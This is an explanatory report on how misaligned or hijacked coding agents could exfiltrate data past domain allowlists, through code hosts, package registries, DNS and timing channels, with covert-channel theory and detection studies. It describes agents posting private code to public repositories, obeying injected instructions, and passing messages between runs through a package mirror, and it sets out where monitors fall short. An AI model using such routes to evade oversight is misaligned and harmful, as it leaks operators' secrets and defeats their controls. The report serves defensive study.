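# Data Exfiltration by Misaligned Coding Agents Through Permitted Developer Services

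## What a coding agent can reach and what a domain allowlist checks

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code over many steps, using tools such as a command shell and a package installer. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes AI agents in general as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for acting at its own discretion. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and gives it work.

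A coding agent usually has to read source code that its operator would rather keep private, and it often runs on a machine that also holds passwords and access keys. Exfiltration means moving data out without permission. Many operators guard against it by restricting egress (the network traffic leaving the machine) with a domain allowlist, which permits connections to named hosts and blocks all others. The question is how much such a list constrains a capable agent that is trying to get data out.

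### The sandbox and the short list of hosts

Operators normally run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI's agent Codex is a typical case. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system lets Codex write only inside the current project folder by default, and its commands have no network access until the user turns it on. In the cloud version, a setup phase first downloads the project's dependencies. OpenAI then removes the operator's secrets from the environment, and the agent starts work offline.

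Staying offline is the safest arrangement, but it is often impractical. Three kinds of service come up again and again:

- **The model provider.** The model generally runs on the provider's servers, so at each step the software around the agent sends the provider the recent conversation, including code that the agent has just read. Even an agent whose commands run offline needs this one connection.
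- **The package registry**, such as PyPI or npm. Nearly all software depends on packages that other people wrote, and the agent has to install them before it can run the project's tests.
- **The code host**, such as GitHub. The project's repository lives there, and the agent delivers its work there.

Published lists follow this pattern but vary widely in length. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* uses twelve entries, mainly because its agents only fetch dependencies and call their models. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a preset of about seventy domains for source control and package management. The "Balanced" setting in Docker's *Policies* already includes model providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries. At the strict end, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on server clusters, denies everything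 by default and typically allows one outside host, the model endpoint.

The longest list, with 205 entries, comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the default list of Anthropic's web-based coding agent. It includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, registries for most popular programming languages, and several model endpoints, but also general cloud platforms and error-reporting services. The list covers a tiny part of the internet, but many of these services exist partly to take in data from the public.

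Operators accept such lists because they interfere fairly little with agents' work. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve agents on 89 command-line tasks under a policy that combined the 205-host list with a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. The researchers found or wrote a working solution for 82 of the tasks. Only one of the other seven failed because of the network list alone. It required a file from Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets that the list omits. The agents' own success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, but the policy restricted files, privileges and network access together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that drop the list caused.

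### What a filtering proxy can read

A domain allowlist needs something to enforce it, and that is usually a proxy, a program that sits between the sandbox and the internet. (Numeric addresses would make a poor basis for the rules, since the addresses of outside services change.) GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents built on the widely used proxy Squid. A connection goes through it roughly like this:

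1. Firewall rules redirect the agent's web traffic to the proxy and drop nearly everything else. A program that ignores its proxy settings ends up there anyway.
2. The agent's program asks to connect to a host, for example api.github.com. The proxy takes the host name from this request, or from a field that TLS, the standard encryption protocol for the web, ordinarily sends unencrypted at the start of a connection.
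3. The proxy compares the name with a list of blocked hosts and then with the list of permitted ones. A name that matches neither gets a refusal.
4. For a permitted name, the proxy connects to the host and passes data in both directions. The program and the host agree on encryption keys between themselves, and the proxy has no copy.

After the fourth step, the proxy does little more than relay encrypted bytes. Squid's *HTTPS (HTTP Secure or HTTP over TLS)* explains that the request to open the tunnel doesn't include the URL's path or query. Those appear only in the encrypted messages sent through the tunnel. The operator can therefore learn the host name, the port, when the connection opened and closed, and how many bytes went each way, but not which account the agent used, which page or repository it addressed, whether it was reading or writing, or what it sent.

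The logs can be even less detailed. Docker's *Network policies* documents a format in which the entry for a host gives the sandbox, the host, the rule that matched, the time of the last request and the number of requests, so fifteen requests to a model provider appear as one line.

Without a proxy, the operator would have even less information. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the level of system calls, gives the example of a package install and a theft of data to an attacker's server. To the operating system, both are connections to a numeric address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Host filtering can distinguish them because it also checks the host name.

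A filter that relies only on the server name in TLS may be unable to read it, because IETF's *RFC 9849* lets clients encrypt that name. A permitted name can also be used to reach a different destination. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a proxy for testing coding agents that guards against this. It refuses a permitted name if the name resolves to an internal address or if the TLS field names a different host. These checks don't limit what an agent can do at the true destination. As Houlamy and colleagues put it, "An allowed domain still gives access to the whole service".

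To see more than the domain, an operator has to decrypt the traffic. The sandbox then trusts a certificate authority that the operator controls, so the proxy can decrypt each request, read it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The proxy in *AgentBouncer* does this, and can base its decision about each request on the method (roughly, whether the request fetches or submits something), the full address and the body. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of an AI model, reports a similar proxy whose rules match paths and methods as well as hosts.

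GitHub leaves decryption off by default because it breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and because traffic is no longer encrypted all the way from the agent's program to the host. The INNOQ developer decided against it to avoid installing certificates throughout the sandbox. Decrypting traffic also doesn't guarantee more detailed checks. Docker's proxy decrypts by default, but operators can write rules only for hosts, ports and address ranges.

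### One agent, three permitted hosts

Suppose an operator permits three hosts, one each for a code host, a package registry and a model provider, and runs a proxy that does not decrypt. (Real services often spread over several host names, which changes nothing important.) The agent has read some private source code, and it now does the following:

| What the agent does | Host name at the proxy | Verdict |
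|---|---|---|
| Installs a package the project needs | Package registry | Allowed |
| Pushes finished work to its operator's repository | Code host | Allowed |
| Posts private code to a stranger's public repository | Code host | Allowed |
| Sends the same code to a server not on the list | Unlisted server | Refused |

The proxy treats the push and the post the same way because its rule checks only the host, and both go to the same one. It has no field for the repository's owner. Timing and volume don't help much to tell them apart either, since a push is supposed to carry source code out of the sandbox, and a post containing a few pages of text may well be smaller than the push.

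The code host checks the agent's credentials before accepting the post. If the agent holds a key that works only on the operator's repository, the code host will reject the post. If it holds an ordinary user's key, it can probably comment on any public repository that accepts comments. So in this example the key's permissions, rather than the allowlist, limit where the agent can post.

GitHub lets large customers stop people on their networks from using outside accounts on github.com, but only if they use what the documentation calls a "break and inspect" proxy. The proxy decrypts the traffic and adds a header naming the company, and GitHub's servers then reject accounts that don't belong to it. Customers whose GitHub service has its own dedicated subdomain don't need the header to separate their traffic. A domain allowlist can therefore distinguish one customer from another when a service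 gives each its own host name, but not on github.com, where customers share a host name.

Access to the model provider can also include more than the model. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a provider's API may offer file storage on a shared account, where one run of an agent could leave material for another. They add that it may offer tools such as web search, which run on the provider's machines, so their traffic never passes through the operator's proxy. The researchers' own system forwards only requests to run the model by default, and it keeps the provider's credentials away from the agent. They describe the general problem as a gap between the policy, which allows destinations, and the task, which needs particular operations at those destinations.

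### Careless, hijacked and misaligned agents

Data can leave a sandbox against the operator's wishes for different reasons, and a domain allowlist helps with some more than others.

A careless agent sends data out by mistake, or pursues its assigned goal by a route the operator didn't intend to allow. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that can't send email but finds that it can still get a message to someone by writing it into a calendar invitation. The agent is pursuing the user's goal with permissions it has, and no malfunction or attack is involved. Princeton University's reply, *RFC AI Agent Security*, adds that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions. A clean trial run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be clean.

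A hijacked agent follows hostile text that an outsider has planted in something it reads, such as a bug report, a web page or a package's documentation. This attack is called prompt injection. In GitHub's example, a comment on an issue tells the agent to send an access token to the attacker's server. The server is not on the allowlist, so the proxy refuses the connection and logs the attempt.

A host list addresses this case most directly, because the attacker needs somewhere to collect the data, and the simplest place is the attacker's own server. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats network policy as the most direct way to break the exfiltration step of such an attack. The list protects less well against an attacker who names a collection point on a permitted service. Docker warns that an agent could exfiltrate data through user-generated content on a domain like github.com. The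 list also stops a careless agent from reaching an unlisted host, but not from pushing to the wrong repository on a listed host.

A misaligned agent knowingly pursues something its operator did not want, with no outside attacker steering it. Whether an agent was misaligned or careless depends on what it knew, which a network log doesn't record. Official categories tend to group misalignment with carelessness. NIST distinguishes adversarial attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that do harm anyway. The third category includes both models with misaligned objectives and models that game their instructions. GitHub's documentation for the Copilot agent lists only two causes of leaks, "surprising behavior" and malicious instructions.

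For defence, however, the difference is large. Someone who plants hostile text has to write it in advance, usually without knowing which hosts the list permits. A misaligned agent is already inside the environment and has whatever working credentials the job came with. It learns which hosts are blocked when its requests fail, and it can spend the whole task looking for another way.

Agents already look for another route when a request is refused during honest work. On one statistics task in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the proxy refused requests to the main servers for R packages in 31 of 36 trials. The agents then tried other servers until they found a permitted one that carried the package. This was legitimate, and a good engineer would have done the same, but an agent with a worse goal could also keep searching after a refusal. Houlamy and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's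 internal tests in 2026, agents used a permitted package mirror to pass messages between runs.

The allowlist restricts a misaligned agent to a few services, but each of them accepts data from many people for many purposes, so the agent would have little reason to try an unlisted server. How much the list limits exfiltration depends on how much data the agent can send through the permitted services and whether anyone would notice.

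## Covert-channel theory and what it proves about confinement

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to keep a program from leaking the data it works on. Most of their results don't depend on the kind of program, so they apply to coding agents too. They explain why a permitted connection is hard to make leak-proof and give a way to estimate how quickly a secret of a given size could get out.

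### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called the service, on private data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the confinement problem is how to make sure that it can't pass the data on to the program's owner. Lampson noted that leaks are harder to deal with than bad work, because bad work gives the customer wrong results to complain about, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

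In Lampson's terms, a coding agent's operator is the customer and the agent is the service. The match is imperfect because Lampson's service has an owner waiting for the data, whereas a misaligned agent may have nobody waiting.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. In a *storage* channel, the service writes to something the operating system maintains and an outsider can read, such as a file. A *legitimate* channel is an output the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, because the service's owner has to get a copy and the exact amount could reveal something about the customer's data. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. A *covert* channel isn't intended to carry information at all. For instance, the service's load on the machine affects the speed of other programs, and someone running one of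 them can notice. Other activity makes this signal noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can still get information through, perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect isn't zero.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks, and an offline sandbox comes close to that. Lampson thought the rule quite impractical and offered a weaker one, which lets a confined program call another if the second is also confined, or if the customer trusts it neither to leak nor to help anyone else leak.

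A domain allowlist that includes a public code host fails this test. The operator can't confine GitHub, so the operator would have to trust it in Lampson's sense. But even an honest code host doesn't meet that condition, because it publishes what users post, and anyone can read a secret posted in a public issue. Shortening the list doesn't help as long as the agent can still post to such a host.

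Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. The customer would compute the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject the job. This works because the customer can calculate the bill alone. A coding agent's operator can't work out in advance what code the agent should write, and so can only check whether the result looks reasonable.

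*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer in the same position, who can tell only that a bill is roughly plausible. The only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's estimated capacity times the number of messages. Lampson had already suggested bounding capacity as the cheaper option for customers willing to accept some leakage. Some current agent designs guarantee no such limit. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) excludes covert channels and data encoded in traffic to permitted hosts from its scope. Only two of its 74 test attacks beat the design, and both encoded data in traffic to permitted hosts.

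Lampson presented these rules as a plausibility argument, not a theorem, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Capacity limits therefore cover only known channels.

### Why storage is easier to close than timing

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner split the problem into two parts, of which storage was the tractable one. The operating system assigns a security label to every place a program can write, and a program that handles secret data may not write to any place with a lower label. Lipner thought that finding all these places was difficult but possible. Once they are found, ordinary access checks can enforce the rule.

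Timing channels were much harder to close. Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that no program could detect what another was doing. But users can still tell time from outside the system. *Confinement* (Hook, 2009) quotes Lipner as saying that "closing the covert channel seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he added that closing such channels may well be impossible where users share physical resources.

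Later work has mostly supported this. Researchers proved in 2012 that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has no storage channels, but Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that no such proof existed for timing channels. They were working towards one. Their approach divides shared hardware such as caches between programs, or resets it whenever the machine switches programs. It also makes each reset take the same time, so its length reveals nothing.

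Mainstream x86 and Arm processors contain state that an operating system cannot reset. An experimental open-source processor with a new reset instruction closed every known channel of this type, with almost no loss of speed or increase in chip area. The proof work still assumes a single processor core and complete isolation between programs.

Neither Lipner's storage rule nor the work on timing channels transfers neatly to coding agents. The storage rule forbids writing to less secret places, but an agent that can open issues or push to a public repository is permitted to do that. An operator can remove that permission by issuing a narrower key only if the job doesn't need it. The work on timing concerns programs that share one machine. A remote server can record when a request arrives, and resetting the local cache doesn't prevent that.

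Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought their field had given up too easily. They argued that many covert channels come from the way systems share hardware among users with different clearances. If each level of secrecy has its own processors, and the levels meet only in specially designed disk drives and network units, a practical system should need no covert channels. This approach is sensible for two sandboxes on one server, but it doesn't help with a package registry, which exists to be shared. An engineer on Multics, an early time-sharing system, writes more generally on the history site Multicians that any dynamically shared resource is a channel if one process can see a different result because of what another did.

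### Overt and covert channels in an agent's traffic

Lampson used the word "covert" for effects like system load. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers later used it for both storage and timing channels, and used "information hiding" for smuggling data inside a permitted message.

Richard Kemmerer's distinction between overt and covert channels, drawn in the early 1980s, is the most useful one for sorting an agent's traffic. An overt channel uses something people normally regard as a data container, such as a file or a buffer, while a covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock or the passing of time. In Kemmerer's method for finding covert channels, the analyst lists every resource against every operation and marks which operations read or change each resource. A storage channel exists if a user with secrets can change an attribute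 of a shared resource and a user without clearance can detect the change. A timing channel also requires a time reference that both can use.

The services a coding agent uses sort roughly as follows:

| Path | Class | Who can read it | What log it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | Overt | Anyone, if the repository is public | The post itself, under an account name |
| Gist (a shared snippet of text or code) | Overt | Anyone if public, otherwise anyone with the link | The gist itself, under an account name |
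| Package publish | Overt | Anyone who can download the package | The registry's release record |
| Commit metadata (author, date, message) | Overt, though the content may be hidden | Anyone who can read the repository | The repository's history |
| DNS lookup | Covert | The resolver and the name servers it asks | The resolver's query log, if the operator keeps one |
| Timing of requests | Covert | The service, and anyone watching the connection | Request times at the proxy, if it records each request |

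Two of these, commit messages and DNS lookups, are borderline. A commit message is meant to hold text, so it is overt by Kemmerer's test, but data hidden in an ordinary-looking message resembles Lampson's bill. DNS, which translates host names into numeric addresses, does carry data, although a lookup is meant to request an address, not send a message. If the sandbox's proxy does all the lookups, and only for permitted names, little data can leave this way.

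The overt paths carry far more data, and they leave a record that identifies an account. The code host or registry keeps that record, so an operator who watches only the proxy won't see it. Covert paths are slow, but logs may not capture them at all. For example, the Docker log format that keeps only a count and the time of the last request wouldn't show the intervals between requests.

### Channel capacity and the time a leak takes

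How slow is slow? Claude Shannon's information theory answers this with channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, set out the definition. Let X be the symbol that the sender puts in and Y the symbol that the receiver gets. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about X beforehand:

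H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the receiver has seen Y, so the difference between the two is the information that got through. The sender can't do anything about the noise but can choose how often to use each symbol. Capacity is the difference under the best choice:

C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

This gives bits per use of the channel. If every use takes the same time, dividing by that time gives bits per second.

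The simplest noisy case has two symbols, 0 and 1, and noise that flips each one with probability p. The sender does best by using both equally often, which makes H(X) exactly 1 bit. After a symbol arrives, the receiver's only doubt is whether the noise flipped it, and that doubt amounts to H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). So

C = 1 − H(p)

Moderate noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it. The capacity is 1 bit per use without noise, 0.53 if one symbol in ten flips, and 0.19 if one in four flips. It reaches zero only when each symbol flips with probability 0.5, because the output is then independent of the input.

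At C bits per second, a message of N bits takes about N/C seconds to send. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds, a little over 4 minutes. A megabyte, or 8 million bits, takes about 93 days.

A rate limit therefore protects bulk data far better than it protects keys. The megabyte takes 31,250 times as long to send as the key at any rate, so a limit strict enough to delay the megabyte for a century would delay the key for about 28 hours. Compression narrows this gap, because source code compresses well and a random key doesn't. Limits make most sense for very large secrets, such as model weights, the huge files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence that bounds how fast an undetected adversary can send weights out but doesn't promise to stop the leak entirely.

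Secrets that expire are a partial exception, since Proctor and Neumann accept slow channels where the data will no longer be secret by the time it has leaked. But to protect a 256-bit access token that expires after an hour, the channel's capacity would have to be below about 0.07 bits per second. The limit also has to cover all the operator's agents together, since a thousand sandboxes, each leaking a different part of the same megabyte at 1 bit per second, would need little more than two hours.

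N/C is least reliable for short messages, because Shannon's result concerns long ones, for which good codes can spread the redundancy needed to correct errors over many bits. Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of them wrong. A spy who wants a single yes-or-no answer and counts repeated replies needs around five hours to be 99 percent sure of it, while N/C would give about an hour and a half.

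Capacity can also understate the risk. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel on which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it passes a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. A channel that delivered 100 bits at once and then only noise would also have zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang propose that designers also set a "small message criterion", which specifies how short a message they will let through, in how much time and with what accuracy. For an operator worried mainly about a stolen key, this seems a better target than capacity alone.

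Lowering a covert channel's capacity usually reduces performance, because it means either slowing the channel or adding noise. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update succeeds only if every user with a higher clearance agrees. One of those users could signal by refusing, and random refusals by the others would add noise to the signal. With thirteen others who each refuse 10 percent of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update then needs nearly five attempts on average. They had a better design for some cases, a buffer called the "pump" that acknowledges messages after randomised delays based on recent response times. They still concluded that high-assurance systems could never be entirely free of covert channels.

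An agent's operator faces the same trade-off when delaying or padding requests. The covert-channel capacity of ordinary web traffic has to be measured.

### The Orange Book thresholds

The best-known attempt to say how much leakage is acceptable is in the US government's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the document came out in August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The figures are in its eighth chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The last three columns here apply N/C to them:

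| Rate | Meaning in the guideline | 256-bit key | 10-kilobyte source file | 1 megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 2.6 seconds | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 4.3 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditing should be possible above this rate | 43 minutes | 9 days | 2.5 years |

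The reasons behind the figures have little to do with the value of any secret. The guideline picks 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print. The lower limit of 1 bit per second reflects the potentially large cost of slowing channels that are deeply built into a system. Millen made the obvious objection: the most valuable thing on a computer is probably a 512-bit encryption key, and it won't stay secret for long at one bit per second. (It would last under nine minutes.)

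Accounts differ on how binding the figures were. Proctor and Neumann describe them as design rules under which a class B2 system had to avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second and be able to record the use of any faster than 0.1 bits per second. Class B3 extended these rules to timing channels. Millen recalls that there were never any requirements, just guidelines. The chapter's wording is closer to Millen's account. It says that removing every channel of 1 bit per second or more may be impractical in some systems, and offers auditing as a way to detect significant leaks.

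Current US guidance sets no numerical limit on covert-channel rates. Under the relevant control in NIST's catalogue, developers should look for covert channels and estimate their maximum rates. An optional addition calls for reducing those rates, but only to "organization-defined values", according to Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*. CSF Tools' *SC-31* lists the control as outside NIST's standard starting sets of controls, the low, moderate and high baselines. An operator who wants a threshold for coding agents has to choose one, and the 1985 figures are a poor guide if the sandbox holds keys.

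### Receivers, shared codes and motives

A damaging leak may need far fewer than 256 bits. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of leaked bits need not limit the harm, because a sender that understands the data can use its few bits to leak the most damaging fact. For a software company, that fact might be whether the next release contains a known, unpatched security hole, which takes only one bit to convey.

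The argument has exceptions. A limit on bits does limit harm if the sender doesn't reason strategically, if sender and receiver have too little common ground to single out the same damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about that fact. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real agents would meet these conditions. Common ground seems especially important for an agent acting alone, because a receiver can't interpret a bit without knowing which question it answers.

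Capacity calculations assume that a receiver is listening and that both sides know the code. A timing channel with a calculated capacity of 1 bit per second might still leak nothing, because nobody is listening or because the listener can't decode what arrives. Millen lists the practical obstacles for a conventional spy, who has to plant a program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it over a long period, while a cooperating program receives it and no alarm goes off. Millen also recounts that at a workshop Bob Morris answered the question of whether anyone malicious had tried this with only "Yes", but the account gives no details.

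A coding agent can already find and encode data, so the receiver is the bigger unknown. It could be an outside accomplice or a later run of the same agent. Lampson's rules forbid a confined program from keeping memory between calls for this sort of reason. In OpenAI's internal tests, some agents in effect gained such a memory by passing messages between runs through a package mirror. Copies of a model might also share habits that serve as a code without prior agreement. Schroeder de Witt cites theoretical work in which capable agents build channels that a passive monitor can't practically detect, in some cases without a secret key. Those results rest on strong assumptions about what the agents share, which would have to be tested for any particular model.

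A channel's capacity limit is the same whether or not the agent is trying to leak data. The limit's main attraction is that defenders don't have to guess the agent's motives, but this also means they can't calculate the probability of a leak from capacity.

Overt channels are much easier for the agent to use. To put private code in a public issue, it needs a working account but no accomplice, and anyone who finds the post can read it without decoding it. The amount it can send depends on the service's size limits, not on the noise and delays that slow a covert channel.

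## Measurements of how much ordinary traffic can hide

A defender can record real traffic and work out the most hidden data it could contain, rather than calculate the capacity of an idealised channel. Two studies that predate coding agents did this for DNS lookups and web requests. Both needed traffic that the defender could read, but they still help identify which of an agent's connections an operator could limit in this way.

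### A ceiling on hidden data in DNS lookups

When a program looks up a domain name, the query often reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can see the name, the record type and the time of the query. A program could send data out by varying any of these, and a site can't block all lookups because nearly all internet communication begins with one.

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, set a limit on daily volume and searched for every machine that might have exceeded it. They didn't try to judge individual lookups, because a sender who needs only one bit a day can send it in a single ordinary-looking query that no analyst could pick out.

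They used lossless compression, which shrinks data so that it can be recovered exactly, to limit how much information the lookups could hide. Suppose a day's lookups compress to n bits. Only about 2ⁿ different outputs are that short, and no two sets of lookups can share an output, or recovery would fail. A sender who stays within n compressed bits therefore has only about 2ⁿ possible messages and can convey about n bits of information at most, whatever code the sender uses. A machine that looks up the same 20-character name every minute sends about 29 kilobytes of names a day, but they compress to a few hundred bytes at most.

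The procedure has four main steps:

1. Group the day's lookups by client machine and registered domain, so that all names under example.com count together.
2. Split each group into the names, the record types and the gaps between lookups.
3. Compress each part with several methods and keep the smallest result. Every result is a valid ceiling, so the smallest is too.
4. Add the three results, and pass the domain to an analyst if the total reaches the threshold.

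Estimating how much data the gaps between lookups can carry also requires an assumption about timing precision. One lookup a second, timed to the millisecond, could in principle carry about 108 kilobytes a day, but varying network delays make timing less precise. In measurements from about a quarter of a million internet addresses, the delay typically varied by 32 milliseconds over ten lookups. Paxson and colleagues assumed that a sender could achieve a timing precision of 10 milliseconds, which was better than three quarters of those machines achieved.

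The method was tested on files of known size sent through DNS channels built for the test. Every estimate was 5 to 11 percent above the true size.

### The threshold and the analysts' work

For sites where Paxson and colleagues could see individual machines, they chose a threshold of 4 kilobytes a day for each pair of machine and domain. That averages about 0.4 bits per second, which is within the Orange Book's acceptable range. Sending a megabyte at that rate would take eight months, but a single day's 4 kilobytes could hold 128 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

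A stricter limit makes much more work for analysts. At one site, lowering the threshold to 256 bytes would have given them about fifty times as many domains to check, and 256 bytes is still enough to hold eight keys.

The full dataset held 230 billion lookups from six sources in the United States and China. Three of them were the kind of organisation that the method was meant for:

| Site | Lookups | Machines on an average day | Domains flagged in the first week | Domains flagged in a typical week |
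|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 57 billion | 10,000 | 16 | 2.0 |
| National research laboratory | 73 billion | 6,800 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 12 billion | 1,300 | 3 | 0.15 |

The researchers sum this up as one or two investigations a week. Only the industrial laboratory's data included timing, so the figures for the other two sites leave out one of the three ways to hide data. The numbers fall after the first week because analysts keep a list of cleared domains and don't recheck them.

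Simpler detectors did much worse because normal DNS traffic is full of strange lookups. One that added up the length of all names sent to each domain raised 200 times as many alerts. On a single day, machines at the national laboratory looked up more than 76,000 names over 100 characters long, and antivirus products, licence servers and a music service all produced names that looked like encoded data. Compression works better because it discounts repetition, however odd the repeated names look.

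Paxson and colleagues confirmed 59 tunnels, meaning channels that carried other communication inside DNS lookups, but did not confirm that any of them was used to steal data. The count needs some caution because 57 of the tunnels came from a much larger feed, dominated by one American internet provider, for which the researchers raised the threshold to 10 kilobytes a day. Of those 57, 42 belonged to a product for evading censorship, ten belonged to a service offering free Wi-Fi access, and the researchers couldn't find out what the other five were for. The remaining two were at the national laboratory, where staff admitted setting them up to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots.

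The guarantee of no missed leaks applies to each machine and domain separately, so it does not limit the total that could leak through several machines or domains combined. It also depends on the analyst judging flagged domains correctly. At the three sites in the table, analysts could not classify 41 of the 833 flagged domains.

A sandbox that runs only a coding agent should produce fewer odd lookups than thousands of office computers, so an operator whose proxy doesn't already limit lookups to permitted names could perhaps set a lower threshold.

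### Counting what is left of a web request

Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, applied a related idea to web browsing. A defender who has seen the earlier traffic can predict most of a web request, because the browser repeats the same headers each time and the address usually comes from a link on a page the server has just sent. The defender can then subtract the expected request from the real one and count only the difference.

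Borders's patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, sets out the counting rules. If a request follows a link exactly, the only new information is which link the user chose and when. For a page with 64 links of one type, the choice takes 6 bits, plus 2 bits to identify the link's group. Timing adds 6 bits if the previous request was at most three seconds earlier. The total is 14 bits, or less than 2 bytes, for a request that might be 1,000 bytes long. If the address differs from every known link, the method also counts the changes needed to turn the closest link into the real address. Text typed into an empty form field counts in full.

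Addresses that a page's scripts create as they run are hard to predict. An earlier version of the system, described in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (Borders and Prakash, 2008), read only the links written directly into each page, but still cut the measured size of six browsing sessions by 94 to 99.7 percent. The later system also ran the scripts in a simulated browser, and the remainder for a webmail session fell from 6 percent of the original size to 0.64 percent.

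Borders then tested the system on a month of browsing by ten people, a total of 507,505 requests. The average request was 980 bytes long. Ordinary compression reduced that to 132 bytes, and subtracting the predictable part reduced it to 15.8.

These averages imply that each person's browsing left about 27 kilobytes a day unexplained, out of roughly 1.6 megabytes. A leak of 100 kilobytes in one day would add only about 6 percent to the raw traffic but would make the unexplained part nearly five times as large. A 256-bit key is much harder to notice because it is only 32 bytes long, about as much as two ordinary requests leave unexplained.

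The test conditions also somewhat favored the method. Borders left out the bodies of webmail requests to protect the volunteers' privacy, and believed that the data contained no unusually large uploads. The averages therefore reflect people who were mostly reading. Borders and Prakash acknowledged that the approach wouldn't work well for email, because most of an email is unpredictable free text.

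### Detecting timing channels

A limit on volume has to allow for the data that timing could carry, even when nobody is using timing to send any. Other researchers have tried to detect timing channels by testing whether the gaps between packets look normal. These tests can catch channels that send far less than a volume limit allows, but they offer no guarantee, since a channel might look normal enough to pass.

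Gianvecchio and Wang (2011), in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, tested four published channels, using 100 samples of 2,000 packets for each. They combined two tests based on entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Shannon's theory:

- **The entropy test** checks the overall mix of short and long gaps. It sorts them into 65,536 ranges, chosen so that normal traffic fills each about equally, and notices when some ranges get too many or too few.
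- **The conditional entropy test** checks the order of the gaps. Real traffic comes in bursts, so one gap partly predicts the next. A channel can get the overall mix right and still have an order that is too random or too regular.

The researchers set each test to give a false alarm on about 1 percent of normal samples and compared them with two older tests. The table gives the share of covert samples that each test caught:

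| Type of timing channel | Two older tests | Entropy test | Conditional entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't resemble normal traffic | 100% and 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a normal mix of gaps | 1% and 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Has a nearly normal mix and order | 3% and 2% | 55% | 95% |
| Slightly delays real traffic | 3% and 3% | 100% | 4% |

For each channel, at least one of the two entropy tests caught 95 percent or more of the samples, but neither test would have been enough alone. The older tests did badly on all but the simplest channel, partly because normal traffic varies so much.

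These are good results for a laboratory, but an operator would have two problems with them. First, reliably detecting the subtler channels took close to 2,000 packets, enough for a channel that carried one bit per gap to send seven 256-bit keys. Second, an operator who checked 10,000 samples a day would get about 100 false alarms a day from each test, compared with one or two investigations a week for the DNS method. If leaks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

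The tests also need a sample of normal traffic for comparison. Gianvecchio and Wang used web traffic and remote login sessions from university networks, where many of the gaps came from people clicking and typing. The gaps in a coding agent's traffic depend on how long the model takes to respond and how long the project's tests run, so an operator would have to record a new baseline and probably update it whenever the model or the type of work changed.

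### Encrypted lookups and agent traffic

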